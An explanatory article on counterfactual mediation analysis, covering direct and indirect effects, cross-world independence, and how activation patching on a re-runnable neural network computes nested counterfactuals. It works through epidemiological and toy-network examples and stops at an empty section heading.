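# Counterfactual mediation analysis of neural networks: estimating cross-world effects in models that can be re-run

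## What is a cross-world effect?

Counterfactual mediation analysis is a family of methods for measuring how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable. For example, when a language model is given the prompt "The capital of France is", its most probable next word is "Paris". Changing "France" to "Italy" makes the most probable word "Rome". The model computes its answer through a hundred or more internal components, including attention heads, which are small units that carry information from one word of the prompt to another. A typical question in mediation analysis is how much of the change in the answer passed through one particular head.

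Epidemiologists studied the general form of this question long before researchers asked it about language models. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, asked how to separate an exposure's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. In 2001 the computer scientist Judea Pearl extended the idea to causal graphs with nonlinear equations in a conference paper, *Direct and Indirect Effects*, available online as Pearl (2013). Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, date the method's wider use on neural networks to 2020, when Vig and colleagues proposed scoring individual neurons and attention heads by causal importance.

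### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for each token position and passes up through its layers. Each layer has several attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feedforward network). A head reads the stream at its own position and earlier ones, then adds its output to the stream at its own position. The MLP reads the stream at one position at a time and adds its output there. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

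After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a researcher can learn little from one logit alone. Many studies therefore use the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, here "Paris" minus "Rome". It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so at zero the two answers are equally likely, and at 4 "Paris" is about 55 times as likely as "Rome".

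### Potential outcomes, and one inside another

A unit is whatever receives the treatment, such as a patient in a drug trial. In the example, the unit is the sentence frame together with the pair of countries that can fill it. The treatment, *a*, and the baseline, *a'*, are the two input conditions being compared. *a* is the prompt with France, which researchers often call the clean prompt, and *a'* is the prompt with Italy, the corrupted prompt. The mediator *M* is a variable on a path from input to output, here the vector that one attention head produces at the last token. The outcome *Y* is the logit difference.

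A potential outcome is the value that a variable would take, for a given unit, if someone set another variable to a stated value. Under the France prompt, *Y(a)* is the logit difference and *M(a)* is the head's output; *Y(a')* and *M(a')* are the same quantities under the Italy prompt. *Y(a, m)* is the logit difference when we use the France prompt and also set the head's output to the vector *m*, regardless of what the head would have computed by itself. Setting the mediator to the value it would take anyway changes nothing, so *Y(a) = Y(a, M(a))*, a rule statisticians call composition.

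Now let *m* be *M(a')*, the value the mediator would take under the other prompt. The result, *Y(a, M(a'))*, is a nested counterfactual because one hypothetical value is an input to another. In the example, it is the logit difference the model would give if the prompt mentioned France but this one head produced the vector it produces for Italy.

No ordinary run of the model combines the France prompt with the head's output for Italy. When the prompt mentions France, the head receives a stream that contains France and outputs *M(a)*. Getting *M(a')* from the head in the ordinary way requires the Italy prompt, which every other component then receives too. The two arguments of *Y(a, M(a'))* therefore belong to different situations, which the literature calls worlds, and no unit can be in both at once. A cross-world effect is an effect whose definition contains a nested counterfactual with *a*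 different from *a'*.

The incompatibility is easier to see in an example with people. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), a review of the statistician's work, describes a trial of an anti-smoking programme among smokers who do not have high blood pressure. Everyone in the programme group quits, and nobody in the other group does. The mediator is whether a participant has developed high blood pressure by the end of the first year, and the outcome is a heart attack within two years. The nested counterfactual is whether a man who quits would have a heart attack if his blood pressure were what it would have been had he gone on smoking. Each man either quits or goes on smoking, so an estimate for people relies on an assumption about how the two worlds relate, called cross-world independence, which no experiment can test.

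### Five effects

The simplest effect is the *total effect*, which is defined without a mediator. It is *Y(a) − Y(a')*, the whole change in the outcome when the prompt changes from baseline to treatment.

The *pure direct effect* is *Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')*. It is the change in *Y* when the prompt switches from Italy to France but the head still produces its Italy vector. "Direct" means only that the change does not go through this mediator. In GPT-2 small, it may well go through the other 143 heads.

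The effect through the head has two versions, because the analyst can change the head alone starting from either prompt. The *pure indirect effect*, *Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')*, is the change in *Y* when the analyst keeps the baseline Italy prompt but gives the head its France vector. The *total indirect effect*, *Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))*, is the drop in *Y* when the analyst keeps the treatment France prompt but resets the head to its Italy vector.

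The *controlled direct effect*, *Y(a, m) − Y(a', m)*, is the change in the outcome when the prompt changes from *a'* to *a* while the mediator is held fixed at a value *m* the analyst chooses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is 4 under the France prompt and −4 under the Italy prompt. With the France prompt and the head's Italy vector it is 1. With the Italy prompt and the head's France vector it is −3. The total effect is then 8, the pure direct effect 5 and the total indirect effect 3, and 5 and 3 make 8. They always add up. Take the total effect, apply composition, then subtract and add the nested counterfactual:

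*Y(a) − Y(a') = [Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a'))] + [Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a'))]*

The first bracket is the total indirect effect and the second is the pure direct effect. The proof uses only composition and does not depend on the form of the equations, so the result holds for any unit and any model.

The pure indirect effect, by contrast, is only 1 in this example, and adding it to the pure direct effect gives 6, not the total effect of 8. Adding it to *Y(a) − Y(a', M(a))*, which epidemiologists call the total direct effect and which is 7 here, does give 8. The two indirect effects differ by 2. This difference is the interaction term, and it is zero when the head and the rest of the model contribute additively. The opening question therefore has two defensible answers. Three eighths of the effect passed through this head if one starts from the run on *a* and changes the head's output, or one eighth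 if one starts from the run on *a'*.

A direct or indirect effect can't always be read as a share of the total effect. In an old example that Pearl retells, a birth-control pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself promotes thrombosis. The direct effect is therefore harmful and the indirect effect protective. Both could be large while the total is near zero, and a percentage of that total would be meaningless. The same can happen when one head pushes the logit difference up and the rest of the model pushes it down.

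### Fixing the mediator at a chosen value

The controlled direct effect also compares two hypothetical situations, but neither depends on what the mediator would have been in some other situation. Anyone who can set both the treatment and the mediator can produce *Y(a, m)*. The analyst chooses *m* and uses the same value for every unit, whereas the pure direct effect uses each unit's own mediator value.

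Another of Pearl's examples shows how pure and controlled direct effects differ. A drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which may alter how well the drug works. One patient takes aspirin if and only if she is on the drug, and the drug cures her only in combination with aspirin. Her pure direct effect is zero because she takes no aspirin without the drug, and the drug does nothing if her aspirin stays at that level. Her controlled direct effect is zero if the analyst fixes her aspirin at none, and a full cure if the analyst fixes it at a normal dose.

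If we also assume that aspirin alone has no effect on her disease, and score a cure as 1 and no cure as 0, we can work out all five effects for her. They appear below, next to those for the prompt pair.

| Effect | Definition | Prompt pair | Aspirin patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | *Y(a) − Y(a')* | 8 | 1 |
| Controlled direct effect | *Y(a, m) − Y(a', m)* | one value for each *m* | 1 with aspirin, 0 without |
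| Pure direct effect | *Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')* | 5 | 0 |
| Pure indirect effect | *Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')* | 1 | 0 |
| Total indirect effect | *Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))* | 3 | 1 |

The patient is an extreme case because the aspirin mediates either all of her cure or none of it, depending on which indirect effect one reports.

The controlled direct effect avoids the second world, but there are two reasons to consider the other effects as well. First, they answer different questions. Pearl imagines a manufacturer who wants to stop a drug from causing headaches and needs to know whether it would still work. After the change, patients would still take aspirin for their other headaches, some a lot and some none. The pure direct effect, averaged over patients, describes this situation, but a controlled direct effect does not, because it fixes one dose for everyone. Second, the pure direct effect is one number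 per unit, while a mediator with *k* possible values has *k* controlled direct effects. The output of an attention head is a vector with a practically unlimited number of possible values.

The third reason, which matters most for the question about the head, is that there is no controlled indirect effect. Holding *M* fixed blocks the route through *M*, but there is no variable we can hold fixed to block the direct route and leave the indirect one open. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect does not give the indirect effect either. If a head's output is identical under both prompts, no effect passes through it. But fixing that output at some third vector may change how strongly the other components respond to the change of country. The subtraction then leaves a nonzero remainder even though the head mediates nothing.

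These distinctions disappear in linear models. If *Y = cA + bM*, where *A* is the input, the direct effect is *c(a − a')* at every value of *M*, and both indirect effects equal *b(M(a) − M(a'))*. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* points out that this is why the distinction between controlled and pure direct effects was unnecessary in the older literature on linear equations. Transformers are not linear, so the choice of effect can change the result.

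### The trouble with "natural"

The most common alternative to the names in the table, "natural" effects, is ambiguous. Robins and Greenland introduced the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect, which sum to the total effect. Pearl renamed their direct effect the natural direct effect, but his natural indirect effect is *Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')*, the pure indirect effect. His two natural effects therefore do not generally sum to the total effect. He proved that the total effect equals the natural direct effect *minus* the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from treatment to baseline. That reverse effect is *Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a)*, the negative of the total indirect effect, so his theorem and the decomposition above are the same equation.

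Other writers use Pearl's term, "natural indirect effect", for the total indirect effect. *Equivalence between direct and indirect effects with different sets of intermediate variables* (2016) credits Pearl with the natural indirect effect but defines it with the treatment held at *a*, which makes it the total indirect effect. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect into Direct, Indirect, and Interactive*, observes that what people often take as "the" indirect effect splits into a pure indirect effect and a part due to interaction, so it too is the total indirect effect. Some statisticians combine the terms, as in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, which distinguishes a "pure natural" from a "total natural" indirect effect. These names are clear but clumsy, and "pure" and "total" are enough without "natural".

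Papers on neural networks often use the term "indirect effect" without specifying which kind. The survey by Mueller and colleagues defines it as the output metric on a normal run minus the metric with the mediator set to an alternative value. If the normal run uses the treatment prompt and the alternative value comes from the baseline, this is the total indirect effect. Swapping the prompts gives the pure indirect effect with its sign reversed. The survey also allows the alternative value to be zero or an average over many inputs, in which case the formula contains no nested counterfactual and the result is neither effect. To tell which quantity a paper reports, a reader has to check which prompt the normal run used and where the alternative value came from.

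### A causal graph with every equation written down

All these definitions assume a causal model, which consists of a graph with arrows from causes to effects and an equation that gives each variable in terms of the variables that point to it. With one mediator, Pearl's scheme reduces to the equations *M = g(A, u)* and *Y = h(A, M, u)*, where *u* stands for everything else about the unit. For the patient on the drug, *u* includes her genes, her habits and other unrecorded factors, and the functions *g* and *h* are also unknown.

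A neural network fits the same scheme, with the graph and equations fully specified. Mueller and colleagues treat the network's computation graph as the full causal graph from input to output, with every component a potential mediator. An arrow runs from one component to another when the first's output is part of the second's input. The equations are the model's computations, with its trained weights as the constants. In the example, *g* is the part of the model that computes this head's output from the prompt, and *h* is the rest, including later heads that take as input what this one added to the residual stream. The later heads' response to this head counts towards the indirect effect.

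Once the prompt pair is given, *u* has nothing left to represent. The tokens and weights determine the logits, and the logit difference is computed before any random sampling of a word from the probabilities. *M(a')* is therefore a definite vector, and *Y(a, M(a'))* is a definite number, the value of *h* at a pair of arguments that no single prompt supplies. Activation patching evaluates *h* at such a pair by replacing an activation in one run with its stored value from another.

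A researcher can have every equation in a network without understanding them, because the full graph is too large to read. Mueller and colleagues therefore describe the aim of the field as finding the few nodes worth keeping in a simpler graph. Besides heads, the candidate mediators they list include single neurons, whole layers, and directions in activation space that correspond to no single neuron. The choice of *M* does not change the equations, but it changes how they are split between *g* and *h*, and therefore changes the direct and indirect effects.

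## Why can such effects not be observed in people?

A docter who gives a patient a drug never learns how that patient would have fared over the same weeks without it. Each person has two potential outcomes, *Y(a)* with the drug and *Y(a')* without it, but only one of them happens. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers usually deal with it by estimating average effects instead of individual ones. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, the two groups resemble each other at the start, and the difference between their average outcomes estimates the population average effect, *E[Y(a) − Y(a')]*.

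Random assignment does not solve the problem for mediation. In an ordinary randomized trial, each potential outcome is observed for some people, but *Y(a, M(a'))* is observed for no one. It does not in general correspond to any intervention that a trial could carry out, as Rockwell, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules*.

Suppose an experimenter can randomise the mediator as well as the treatment. She then sees *Y(a, m)* for each participant at the *m* she assigned. For some participants, that *m* will happen to equal *M(a')*, so their recorded outcome is the nested counterfactual. But she can't identify these participants, because she can't observe what the mediator of a person under treatment *a* would have been under *a'*. Lok (2015), in *Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects*, makes the same point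 about patients whose mediator happens to be the same with and without treatment.

### Two populations that no experiment can tell apart

An invented example shows how much can depend on the missing information. The treatment is a drug (*a* = 1), the baseline is no drug (*a'* = 0), the mediator is whether a person takes aspirin, and the outcome is 1 if the person recovers and 0 otherwise. Without the drug, half the people would take aspirin. The drug gives everyone a headache, so everyone on it takes aspirin (*M(1)* = 1). Nobody recovers without the drug, with or without aspirin, so *Y(0, m)* = 0.

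In population 1, the drug cures a person exactly when her aspirin use is the same as it would have been without the drug. In population 2, the drug cures a person exactly when her aspirin use is different from what it would have been without the drug.

| Population | Share of people | *M(0)* | *Y(1, 0)* | *Y(1, 1)* | *Y(1, M(0))* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | half | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
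| 2 | half | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | half | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An experimenter can intervene on these variables in five ways:

- If she withholds the drug and leaves aspirin alone, half the people take aspirin and nobody recovers.
- If she withholds the drug and fixes aspirin use at either value, nobody recovers.
- If she gives the drug and leaves aspirin alone, everyone takes aspirin and half recover.
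- If she gives the drug and forbids aspirin, half recover.
- If she gives the drug and requires aspirin, half recover.

Every result is the same in both populations, and a larger trial would not change that. Recording what each participant was about to take before overriding that choice would not help either, because everyone on the drug is about to take aspirin.

The nested counterfactual *Y(1, M(0))* nevertheless averages 1 in population 1 and 0 in population 2. The average outcome on the drug, *E[Y(1)]*, is 0.5 in both. The total indirect effect, *E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))]*, is therefore −0.5 in population 1 and +0.5 in population 2, and the pure direct effect is 1 and 0 respectively. If the manufacturer removed the headaches, the cure rate would rise from 50% to 100% in population 1 and fall from 50% to zero in population 2, but no trial of the existing drug could show which would happen.

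The experiments fail because the size of an indirect effect depends on whether the people whose mediator changes most under treatment are also those whose outcome responds most to the mediator (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018, *Graphical models for mediation analysis*). This cannot be determined from averages. In an example from Imai's 2022 lecture slides, *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, the treatment raises the mediator by 0.2 on average and the mediator raises the outcome by 0.2 on average, yet the average indirect effect is −0.2.

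### Cross-world independence and the mediation formula

Identification means showing that the available data, under stated assumptions, fix a single value of the quantity sought. For *E[Y(a, M(a'))]* the standard extra assumption is cross-world independence:

*Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a')* for every *m*,

where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". In the example, this would mean that knowing whether a person takes aspirin without the drug is no help in predicting whether the drug, combined with a given aspirin use, would cure her. Both populations violate it as badly as possible, since *M(0)* determines *Y(1, m)* completely.

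The derivation starts by sorting people according to the mediator value they would have under the baseline:

*E[Y(a, M(a'))] = Σₘ E[Y(a, m) | M(a') = m] · P(M(a') = m)*

This step needs no assumption. The group under *a'* supplies the second factor, but the first factor concerns the outcome under *a* among people chosen by their mediator under *a'*, and no experiment can assemble that group. Cross-world independence allows us to drop the condition:

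*E[Y(a, M(a'))] = Σₘ E[Y(a, m)] · P(M(a') = m)*

Each factor now involves only one world. One experiment sets both treatment and mediator and estimates *E[Y(a, m)]*. Another sets only the treatment, to *a'*, and estimates how often each mediator value occurs.

Many researchers can randomise the treatment but not the mediator. They have to replace *E[Y(a, m)]* with the average outcome among people who received *a* and happened to have mediator value *m*. That is legitimate if, among people who received *a*, *Y(a, m)* is independent of *M(a)*, which rules out an unmeasured common cause of mediator and outcome. It also requires that some people who received *a* do have the value *m*, a condition called positivity. The result is the mediation formula:

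*E[Y(a, M(a'))] = Σₘ E[Y | A = a, M = m] · P(M = m | A = a')*

When researchers have measured common causes of the mediator and outcome, such as age, before treatment, they apply the formula within each group of people who share the same values of those causes and then average over the groups. Randomising treatment and mediator together would ensure that the other independence assumptions hold, but *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that no physical experiment can do this for the cross-world assumption.

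In the aspirin example the final version cannot be evaluated, because nobody on the drug goes without aspirin and *E[Y | A = 1, M = 0]* has no data behind it. The version that combines two experiments does work. Half the people recover on the drug without aspirin, half recover on the drug with it, and each aspirin value has probability one half under the baseline, so

*0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.*

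The calculated total indirect effect is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for both populations, but the true values are −0.5 and +0.5. Zero would be correct in a third population, an equal mixture of the first two, where a person's aspirin habit is unrelated to her response. The five experiments would give the same results there too, so the assumption is the only reason to choose zero over the other two values.

### Pearl's model and Robins's model

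Whether a researcher may assume cross-world independence depends on which causal model she takes her graph to represent. Pearl's is the nonparametric structural equation model with independent errors, or NPSEM-IE. "Nonparametric" means that the equations can have any form. For one mediator they are the two given earlier, except that each has its own *u* for everything else about the person:

*M = g(A, u_M)* and *Y = h(A, M, u_Y)*,

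and the model requires *u_M* and *u_Y* to be independent of each other. Cross-world independence follows at once. *M(a') = g(a', u_M)* varies between people only through *u_M*, and *Y(a, m) = h(a, m, u_Y)* only through *u_Y*, so they are independent whether or not *a* and *a'* are the same.

Robins's alternative is the "finest fully randomized causally interpretable structured tree graph" (FFRCISTG) model. It restricts only potential outcomes that belong to the same world. For the mediation graph, *M(a)* and *Y(a, m)* must be independent of the treatment a person received, and *Y(a, m)* must be independent of *M(a)* among people who received *a*. An experiment could in principle contradict each of these conditions. The model does not restrict how *Y(a, m)* relates to *M(a')*. Pearl's model is a special case that adds the cross-world conditions, as Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025) explain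 in *Bounds for causal mediation effects*.

Both aspirin populations satisfy Robins's model. Everyone on the drug takes aspirin and nobody off the drug recovers, so aspirin use is constant in one world and recovery is constant in the other. The two therefore cannot be correlated within either world. Pearl's model excludes both populations.

The argument for Pearl's model is that it seems to require little more than a familiar condition. Lok interprets cross-world independence as requiring the researcher to record all common causes of the mediator and the outcome, which resembles the assumption behind most non-randomised studies. If the researcher has recorded them all, the remaining influences on the two variables should be unrelated in any world.

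Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, give a hypothetical example in which the usual check reveals no problem. The treatment is knee replacement, the mediator is whether a patient over 50 walks faster than 0.8 metres per second, and the outcome is quality of life. Some patients have a gene that damages the knee and slows walking. The gene cannot damage an artificial knee, so it has no effect on walking speed after surgery. It also impairs healing, so patients with the gene have worse scars and a lower quality of life if they have surgery, but no scars if they don't.

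The gene therefore affects the mediator only in people who don't have surgery, and the outcome only in people who do. It is not a common cause of both in either group, and ordinary analyses of the effect of surgery, or of walking speed, are unbiased. But *M(0)* and *Y(1, m)* both depend on the gene, so cross-world independence fails. Andrews and Didelez call such a variable a cross-world confounder.

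No study has found a gene with all these properties, and Andrews and Didelez concede that such cases are hard to imagine. A defender of Pearl's model can also correctly reply that the gene belongs in the graph, and that independence returns once someone measures it. But data on surgery, walking speed and quality of life would give no one a reason to look for the gene, so how far we can trust the assumption depends on what we know about the biology.

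Andrews and Didelez computed the true effects and the mediation formula's results for 327,680 parameter settings of the knee model to see how large the error might be. When quality of life was a continuous score, the formula was off by up to 3.3 points, about three times the standard deviation of the random variation left in the score. When it was a yes-or-no outcome, the largest error within the settings they considered plausible was only 0.04, but that was almost 70% of the small direct effect. The errors were largest when treatment, mediator and gene interacted strongly.

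### When the treatment changes a confounder

Even under Pearl's model, the effect is not identified if the treatment affects a variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. Steen and Vansteelandt illustrate this with JOBS II, a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent 552 others a booklet of tips. The mediator is finding a job and the outcome is depression. The workshops may also raise a person's confidence, *L*, which can help her find work and relieve depression directly.

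With *L* in the model, the two potential outcomes become

*M(a') = g(a', L(a'), u_M)* and *Y(a, m) = h(a, m, L(a), u_Y)*.

One contains the person's confidence without the workshop and the other her confidence with it. Someone who is confident in one case will probably be confident in the other, so the two are dependent even though *u_M* and *u_Y* are not.

Measuring confidence does not solve this problem, because identification would require the joint distribution of *L(a)* and *L(a')*, and a study can observe only one of them in each participant. Adjusting for the measured value in the usual way also blocks the path from workshop to confidence to job to depression, which is part of the indirect effect. Researchers call such a variable a recanting witness, and path patching has to deal with the same obstacle in networks.

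Such effects can be estimated in people under stronger assumptions. In a linear model, the workshop raises everyone's confidence by the same amount, so a person's confidence with the workshop can be calculated from her confidence without it, and vice versa. A weaker assumption is that the workshop doesn't change how people rank in confidence, since a person's rank in one group then determines the confidence she would have in the other. Andrews and Didelez knew of no applied study that had used this second assumption.

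### Assuming no interaction

Each alternative to assuming cross-world independence makes a different assumption, gives a less precise answer, answers a different question, or requires a special kind of experiment.

Robins and Greenland showed in 1992 that the effects are identified without assuming cross-world independence if *Y(a, m) − Y(a', m)* is the same at every *m* for each person. The pure direct effect then equals the controlled direct effect, which an experiment can estimate. But a researcher can check this condition only on average, not for each person. In both aspirin populations, the average controlled direct effect is 0.5 with or without aspirin, so a test for interaction would find none. Yet the condition fails for every person, because each person's effect is 1 at one aspirin value and 0 at the other.

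### Bounds

A researcher can avoid adding an assumption by reporting the range of values that the data allow. With yes-or-no variables, *E[Y(1, M(0))]* is the sum, over the two values of *m*, of the probability that *Y(1, m)* = 1 and *M(0)* = *m*. Experiments give the separate probabilities of these two events, *p* and *q*. The probability of both is at least *p + q − 1*, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of *p* and *q*.

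In the aspirin example *p* and *q* are both one half, so each term lies between 0 and 0.5 and the sum lies between 0 and 1. The total indirect effect therefore lies between −0.5 and +0.5. Populations 1 and 2 are at the two ends of this range, so no analysis of the same experiments could narrow it. Unlike confidence intervals, such bounds would be just as wide with an infinite sample. In one of Andrews and Didelez's knee scenarios, the bounds on a direct effect close to zero ran from −0.42 to 0.57.

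The bounds get wider still if the mediator and outcome may have unmeasured common causes. In another set of slides, *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2012) give bounds derived by Arvid Sjölander for a trial that randomises only the treatment. These bounds always include zero, so, as Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto note, they never determine the sign of the indirect effect.

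In December 2025 Breum and colleagues compared the two kinds of bound. With one mediator, Sjölander's bounds are always at least as wide as those that relax only cross-world independence, as expected from their weaker assumptions. Breum and colleagues also derived new bounds for two mediators in sequence. In some numerical examples with two mediators, the bounds that allowed for unmeasured common causes were tighter at one end. This is possible because neither set is guaranteed to be sharp, meaning that the data may rule out some of the values inside it. Where both sets are valid, a researcher can take the higher of the lower limits and the lower of the upper limits.

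### Random draws in place of individual values

Randomised interventional effects are a different estimand, which replaces each person's own *M(a')* with a random draw from the distribution of *M(a')* in the population, or among people with the same covariates. The draw does not depend on the person's other potential outcomes, so the mediation formula identifies these effects without cross-world independence.

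In the aspirin example, a coin toss would decide whether each person on the drug takes aspirin. Half the people in either population would recover, and the interventional indirect effect is zero. This is correct for the coin-toss policy, but it doesn't show that half the people in each population have an individual indirect effect of −1 or +1.

The measure can also show an indirect effect where none exists. Suppose the drug makes half the patients take aspirin, but aspirin does nothing for them. The other half never take aspirin, with or without the drug, but would recover if they did. The drug therefore cures nobody by way of aspirin. Yet a random draw from the mediator distribution under the drug gives aspirin to half of the second group, so the interventional indirect effect is 0.25. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) concludes more generally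 that, without stronger assumptions, these effects don't meet criteria that a true measure of mediation should satisfy. Interventional direct and indirect effects may also not add up to the total effect, particularly when the treatment changes a confounder.

Lok's version, which she calls organic effects, requires only a second intervention that returns the mediator to its untreated distribution, given its common causes with the outcome, and that has no other effect on the outcome. For a drug that lowers blood pressure, the second intervention might be salt. A trial with three groups (untreated, treated, and treated with added salt) can check both requirements. Nobody has to set the mediator to an exact value, which is often a vague idea because, for example, there are many ways to bring a person's body mass index to 25, and each may affect her health differently. The result still describes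 a distribution, and whether it matches the nested counterfactual again depends on cross-world independence.

### Splitting the treatment

The separable effects approach supposes that a treatment may have two components, one that affects the outcome only through the mediator and one that affects it only by other routes. It replaces *Y(a, M(a'))* with the outcome of giving the first component at level *a'* and the second at level *a*. This is an ordinary intervention in one world, and a future trial could carry it out with four groups, one for each combination of levels.

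In the aspirin example, suppose one ingredient of the drug causes the headaches and another provides the cure. People given a version without the first ingredient would take aspirin just as they would without the drug. All of them would recover in population 1 and none in population 2, so adding a trial group that receives this version would distinguish the two populations, which the five experiments could not do.

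This approach requires that the treatment can be split into components that each act only by their own route. In *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, Nabi and Benkeser (2026) consider this reasonable for some vaccines, where one constituent produces immunity and another produces side effects, but more contentious elsewhere.

Until someone makes the separate components, researchers have to work from data on the whole treatment, and the gain is smaller. Breum and colleagues found that when the mediator and outcome may have unmeasured common causes, the sharp bounds on separable effects are identical to those on the effects defined by nested counterfactuals. They applied both approaches to a trial of early peanut consumption, using data on 530 infants who had tested negative for the allergy at the start. By the age of five, 13.7% of those who avoided peanuts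 were allergic, compared with 1.9% of those who ate them. The mediator was whether the ratio of two peanut-specific antibodies was above average. Both approaches gave a direct effect of 0.066, a little over half of the total difference of 0.118, but both estimates are valid only if antibodies and allergy have no unmeasured common cause.

### A marker for the missing mediator value

In September 2026 Nabi and Benkeser asked what it would take to rewrite a nested counterfactual as an average of ordinary one-world quantities. Their answer is a susceptibility marker, a trait *S* that exists before treatment and shows what a person's mediator would be under the baseline. For a yes-or-no mediator it has to meet two conditions. People with *S* = 0 never have the mediator, treated or not, and people with *S* = 1 always have it when untreated. Together these imply that *S = M(0)*, so

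*E[Y(1, M(0))] = E[Y(1, 1) | S = 1] · P(S = 1) + E[Y(1, 0) | S = 0] · P(S = 0).*

One example is COVID-19 vaccination and myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that can follow either the vaccine or the infection. Infection is the mediator, and the marker identifies people who would catch the virus if unvaccinated. The pure direct effect is a weighted average of two controlled direct effects, one with infection present among the people the marker identifies and one with infection absent among everyone else.

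The aspirin example fits if we code the mediator as going *without* aspirin, so that the marker shows who habitually abstains. Researchers could then run a trial that sets both drug and aspirin, and report the results separately for abstainers and habitual users. In population 1, the abstainers recover without aspirin and the users recover with it, so the average is 1. In population 2, the same calculation gives 0.

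The conditions imply that treatment can move the mediator in only one direction. In the vaccine example, vaccination can prevent an infection but never cause one. The marker must also be exact rather than a rough predictor of infection. If researchers can observe the marker, trial data can reveal some violations of the conditions, such as an unvaccinated person who is marked susceptible but stays uninfected. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that the conditions are plausible in most settings.

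### Treating one person twice

The most direct approach is to observe the same person under both conditions. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) examines a crossover design that does this. The experimenter first applies the baseline and records the mediator, then applies the treatment while holding the mediator at its recorded value. The outcome in the second period is *Y(a, M(a'))*. In the aspirin example, she would record who takes aspirin when not given the drug, then give everyone the drug and have each person take or skip aspirin as before. Everyone would recover in population 1 and nobody in population 2.

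This works only if holding the mediator fixed has no effect of its own, so that aspirin taken on instruction works like aspirin taken by choice. The first period must also not affect the second. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) calls such carryover effects the main source of bias when researchers treat the same people twice. The usual precaution is to randomise the order of the two conditions in the hope that the carryover cancels out, but according to the paper this is often too optimistic. Here the experimenter cannot randomise the order, because she has to record *M(a')* before she can impose it.

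An experimenter who can encourage a mediator value but not enforce it can use a variant of the design that randomizes encouragement in the second period. *Experimental Designs for Identifying Causal Mechanisms* shows that this variant is informative about only a subset of the population.

Robins and Greenland recognized in 1992 that checking cross-world independence would require a crossover trial without carryover, in which everything returns to its original state between the two periods. Andrews and Didelez say that such a trial is rarely possible. A patient who recovers in the first period is no longer ill in the second, and a job seeker who has attended a workshop cannot unlearn what it taught. A neural network with fixed weights can restart from exactly the same state, so two runs per unit would be enough to tell the aspirin populations apart.

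## How does re-running a network compute them?

Activation patching means running a model on one input while replacing a chosen activation with the value it took on another input. Some papers call it causal tracing or an interchange intervention. It has the same design as the crossover trial, but without carryover, because processing a prompt does not change a network's weights.

### Four runs

For one prompt pair and one mediator, the whole calculation takes four runs:

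1. Run the model on the treatment prompt *a*. Store the mediator's activation, *M(a)*, and record the outcome, *Y(a)*.
2. Run the model on the baseline prompt *a'*. Store *M(a')* and record *Y(a')*.
3. Run the model on *a* again. When the computation reaches the mediator, overwrite its activation with the stored *M(a')* and let the later layers continue from there. The outcome is *Y(a, M(a'))*.
4. Run the model on *a'* again and overwrite the mediator with *M(a)*. The outcome is *Y(a', M(a))*.

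Run 3 puts a corrupted activation into the clean run, which is called noising, and run 4 puts a clean activation into the corrupted run, which is called denoising. In the two-country example, the input to run 3 is the France prompt, but the chosen head adds its Italy vector to the residual stream at the last token. Everything before the head computes the same values as in the clean run, and everything after it runs with the replacement in place.

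A toy network shows the arithmetic. It has one input *x*, one hidden value *m* and one output *y*:

*m = 2x* and *y = x + 3m + xm*.

The treatment is *x* = 1 and the baseline is *x* = 0. In run 1, *m* is 2 and *y* is 1 + 6 + 2 = 9. In run 2, *m* and *y* are both 0. Run 3 combines *x* = 1 with *m* = 0 and gives *y* = 1. Run 4 combines *x* = 0 with *m* = 2 and gives *y* = 6.

| Effect | Subtraction | Toy network |
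|---|---|---|
| Total effect | run 1 − run 2 | 9 − 0 = 9 |
| Total indirect effect (noising) | run 1 − run 3 | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| Pure indirect effect (denoising) | run 4 − run 2 | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Pure direct effect | run 3 − run 2 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Interaction term | noising − denoising | 8 − 6 = 2 |

The first three runs are enough to split the total effect exactly, into 8 and 1. Run 4 also gives the pure indirect effect and the interaction term, which here comes from the product *xm*. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (*The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, 2026) prove the same correspondence for transformers and observe that most researchers use noising to measure a component's importance. Their paper uses "natural indirect effect" for the result of noising, which is the total indirect effect.

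### What determinism contributes

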